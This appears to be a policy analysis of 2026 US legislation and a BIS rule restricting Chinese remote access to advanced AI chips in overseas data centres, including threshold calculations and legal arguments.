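In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued that China shouldn't be able to rent technology it can't buy. Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, considered the bill more urgent because Trump had dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Nobody spoke against the bill, so the record contains no reasons for the 22 votes against it.

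Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington State, told the House that the bill covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and he listed the dangerous uses that appear in the Senate version. The text the House passed is not limited to those people or uses, so it grants a much broader power than he described.

Outside Congress, the disagreement is partly about how much computing power is at stake. IAPS cites reports that Chinese users may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which it estimates would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. If that is anywhere near correct, CSET's 2024 view that the problem was small no longer holds. The estimate leaves unresolved the Software & Information Industry Association's concern about American competitiveness. The Senate bill makes a concession on this point by requiring Commerce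 to tell Congress how any rule would affect the competitiveness of American cloud providers.

The legislation was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm gave it a "meaningful chance" of passing, alone or as part of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The 2018 act will contain no explicit power over remote access until the two chambers agree on one text and it becomes law.

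### Two narrower measures

In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for exports of H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The new rule requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, and a list of remote users. These conditions come with a license to export physical chips, so they would not have applied to Shenzhen University, which rented time on chips that Amazon kept.

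The Cloud Security Act is aimed directly at American cloud companies, but it relies on them to report voluntarily. Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, announced the bill on June 26, 2026, and introduced it as H.R. 9546 on June 30. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026). Federal privacy law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving the government their customers' content or records. The bill would make an exception to let a company share them with Commerce if it suspects misuse by a customer linked to a US adversary, according to Gottheimer's announcement, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

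In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying their users' identities. That describes Gottheimer's January draft much better than the announced bill. Under the draft, providers would have had to verify all their foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies if one had links to a specified foreign entity. The announced bill is weaker because a provider could still choose not to ask who is behind a reseller. It does remove a real legal risk for a company that has already noticed something suspicious.

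### What the providers changed themselves

AI companies can refuse customers without waiting for Congress. In September 2025 Anthropic closed an exception that had let Chinese companies use Claude through subsidiaries in supported countries. It barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. The change made little difference to the chip-design center in the tenders because the exception had probably never covered it.

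Microsoft imposed a milder restriction in October 2024, limiting its Azure OpenAI service in mainland China to business customers. Individual subscribers lost access, but companies such as Changan could still use the service. Both policies depend on the provider knowing who holds an account, which a reseller can obscure. They also apply only to finished models, so neither would stop a Chinese university from renting A100s or H100s and running its own software on them.

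## Would the November 2026 rule have stopped these purchases?

By 2026 the rental trade had grown well beyond the university purchases on the Reuters list, such as Shenzhen University's for $28,000. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, sells Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed associate helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the company and Nvidia.

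Renting out the chips was legal, but US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would have been illegal. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad instead of renting them. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses. The opening dates from May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set different license terms for advanced chips depending on the destination. The rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added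 a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced closed models. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access.

### What the new rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" in the rule where it used to write "artificial intelligence." The new term does not limit the rule to more advanced AI, and the A100 and H100 are both powerful enough to fall under it.

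A supplier now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to customers headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, a group that includes China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the BIS measure of processing power, added up across the chips. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some.

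The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it covers a data center in London that rents enough chips to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. Johnson misreads the rule as applying to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm, explains several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid:

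- **Linked data centers.** A provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several sites if those sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Later changes of use.** If a data center abroad starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, whoever makes the change needs a license, even if that party had no role in the original export.
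- **Foreign-made servers.** A foreign product with a small enough share of American content normally escapes the EAR. BIS has removed that exception where the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so building an American chip into a foreign server does not help.

Data centers already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." This is a strong threat to an operator that needs more American chips every year, but less so to one that has all the chips it wants.

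BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model and a provider may not be able to see which application a customer is running.

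A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption lets Amazon equip a data center in Singapore without this license, but Amazon must still meet the remote-access requirement if the data center serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

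### The tenders against the threshold

An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an H100 has 15,840, so the number of chips it takes to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,404 A100s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

That is about 300 servers of A100s or 95 of H100s, counting eight chips per server, the size clouds usually rent out. Four of the Reuters cases include enough detail for a comparison, assuming Shenzhen University used one H100 server at a time.

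| Institution | Chips | Total TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC's Suzhou institute | 4,000 A100s | 19,968,000 | 166% |
| Tsinghua University | 80 A100s (the minimum it sought) | 399,360 | 3.3% |
| Shenzhen University | 8 H100s (assumed) | 126,720 | 1.1% |
| SUSTech | 8 A100s | 39,936 | 0.3% |

Only the USTC request exceeds the threshold by itself. The Fujian college's document also mentions more than 4,000 A100s, but its contract was too small to pay for close to that many for long. That purchase would exceed the threshold only if BIS counted every chip a customer's account could reach, but then almost any account with a large cloud provider would exceed it too.

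TPP measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how long a customer rents them. Shenzhen University's whole budget could have paid for 758 H100s for about three hours, which would have put it over the limit. A customer renting 757 H100s for a year would stay under the limit and get nearly 3,000 times as much computing. At the efficiency Meta achieved, 757 H100s could train the smallest Llama 3.1 model in about 80 days, the 70-billion-parameter model in a little over a year, and the largest in more than four and a half years. The threshold therefore limits training the largest models much more than training smaller ones or adapting models that others have trained.

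### Do small customers add up?

For the smaller purchases, the answer depends on whether a data center has to count its Chinese customers together. BIS's summary refers to data centers that supply significant volumes of computing to "companies," but its description of the new requirement refers to "an entity." Among law firms, Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes computing power provided to "an entity," while Morrison Foerster uses "companies."

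The threshold seems more likely to apply to all customers combined than to each one separately. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which makes most sense if the total matters. A combined limit also fits the rule's purpose, since a limit on each customer would let a Chinese company split a large order among several buyers. But the firm lists the threshold and how to add up customers' use as key issues for public comment, so BIS may still have to clarify them.

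If the limit applies to all Chinese customers' combined use, a large provider would probably pass it quickly. Ninety-five H100 servers is a small number for Amazon, which advertises clusters of up to 20,000 H100 chips. Once its Chinese customers together used more than 95 servers in one group of linked data centers, new chips for those data centers would need a license. Even a purchase as small as Shenzhen University's would count toward that total. The provider could apply for the license or cap its Chinese customers' use below the limit. Under a cap, whether the university got its twelve days on a server would depend on how much other Chinese customers were using.

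Resellers matter less under this rule than under the customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024. Yunda Technology, which supplied Shenzhen University's account, is Chinese, so Amazon would have had to count the account even without knowing who was using it. A reseller in Singapore with no Chinese owner would be harder to spot. BIS covers "indirect" access and requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. But a Chinese university that buys from such a reseller does not own it, so the provider would need some other reason to know about the university.

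The rule very probably covers universities, although "companies" would be an odd word for them. BIS uses "entity" when it describes the requirement itself, and it calls the requirement a "logical extension" of the 2023 headquarters rule, which also applies to entities.

### Which data centers does the rule reach?

The rule does not appear to cover chips in the United States. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located," but the license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer (one within a foreign country). Amazon does none of these when it buys a chip in the United States and installs it in Virginia. BIS also describes the aim as controlling computing power in foreign data centers. An American provider could therefore respond to the rule by moving its Chinese customers to servers in the United States.

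That would still let a Chinese customer log in to an American data center, the arrangement the Reuters headline suggested. One reason to tolerate this is that US authorities can obtain records from a server in Virginia more easily than from one in Malaysia, but a customer can download a trained model from either place. If BIS wanted to stop Chinese developers from training on American chips at all, it would need a power like the one in the Remote Access Security Act, which covers remote use wherever the chip is.

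The rule's provisions on changes of use and existing services cover chips already installed abroad. They would apply to Amazon's H100s in Tokyo or London, even though those chips arrived before November 2026.

Shenzhen University's purchase would therefore have gone ahead without a license if the servers were in the United States. If they were abroad, the rule would have affected the purchase only if BIS adds customers together and Amazon's other Chinese business took the total over 12 million TPP.

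The USTC request is large enough, but the location of its chips is unknown. If they were in a third country, the provider would have needed a license, and BIS would have had good grounds to refuse one after it put USTC on the Entity List in May 2024. If they were in China, BIS could still argue that the rental was an in-country transfer, but it would have no practical way to stop a Chinese company from renting out machines it already had.

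### Does it cover Claude and OpenAI's models?

Three institutions on the Reuters list wanted finished models. The rule's language could be read to cover them, because BIS includes indirect access to computing power "to or for" a Chinese entity, and chips in a data center do computing for a university when it queries a model. BIS also says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models.

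The narrower reading is more convincing because the customer of a finished model gets answers but has no control over the chips. BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and did not announce a new one on the use of models. Wiley Rein also concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. Since 2014, that position had included software that customers use online without downloading.

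The amounts in the tenders would hardly have mattered in any case. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the models that Sichuan University could have used, but if one had a trillion parameters, the university's 40 million tokens would have taken

40 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹² = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which a single A100 at full speed could do in three days. The Azure sale to Sichuan University would almost certainly still be possible under this rule. So would the chip-design center's purchase of access to Claude, although Anthropic's own terms would forbid it.

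### Can BIS do this without a new law?

Latham & Watkins write that the Remote Access Security Act passed the House partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's powers over remote access. BIS issued its rule without waiting for the Senate, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Johnson reports that BIS also used that act to skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect.

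BIS's position is strong for new shipments. Sending an H100 to Malaysia is an export by any definition. BIS already made licenses depend on who would receive an item and how they would use it, and the rule adds one more use to ask about.

BIS's legal argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. For these, BIS has to treat a change in a data center's customers as an in-country transfer, which it had not done for cloud rentals before. The argument is plausible because the definition of an in-country transfer covers a change of end use or end user. But an operator could reply that it is still the user of its own chips and still uses them to sell computing power, and that BIS told the industry in 2009 that such sales were outside the EAR. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle this dispute in BIS's favor.

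Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies "significant but contestable." Wiley Rein says that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving Chinese customers remote access. The industry has a strong case for having relied on the old position, since BIS had put it in writing more than once.

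BIS may be able to apply the 2023 headquarters rule to some projects. It describes the rule as covering chips exported "for" Chinese-headquartered entities, which could include chips that another company bought and installed mainly to serve one Chinese client. That argument would not work against an ordinary cloud provider with thousands of customers. BIS's May 2026 guidance also complicates that argument. As Holland & Knight (2026) point out, BIS told "bona fide" data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice," and it did not define "bona fide."

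### Who wrote the rule, and who will enforce it?

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's publication, The Next Web, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The announcement came during a public quarrel. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help Commerce counter criticism.

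The rule's unusual drafting does not make it invalid, since BIS issued it under its own authority. The practical worry is that BIS must now interpret and enforce a text it has publicly attributed to others. Trump also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Officials could weigh the same concern when they decide licenses case by case.

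Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not give country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries, or show how much of the problem new licenses would solve compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The Megaspeed case gives this objection some force. If the company did send chips to China, it broke existing rules, and the investigation has been under way since 2024. But a license requirement for Malaysia lets officials examine a large order before the chips leave, when it is much easier to stop them.

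### What it costs providers and host countries

Data centers have to find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, and track how much computing power Chinese customers use across linked sites. Small providers may find it cheaper to turn Chinese customers away. That would not be much of a drawback for a government that wants less rental to China, but it would also exclude customers whose work is harmless, such as a university department that needs a few servers for computer science.

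The rule addresses one of the main objections to earlier proposals, which CSET had raised in 2024, that foreign clouds would take over the business if Washington restricted American ones. Because the new requirement is tied to the chip, it applies to a Malaysian or Indian provider as much as to Amazon, at least while foreign providers depend on American hardware. It may now even favor American providers, which can serve Chinese customers from data centers in the United States and can supply their own data centers in the five countries without the new destination license. The rule does not address CSET's other concern, that Chinese developers who lose access will buy more Chinese chips.

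Host governments also face some risk. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible responses, including import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A country could therefore lose trade in unrelated goods because of what a private data center did. Singapore and Malaysia have the most immediate reason to worry, given the Megaspeed investigation.
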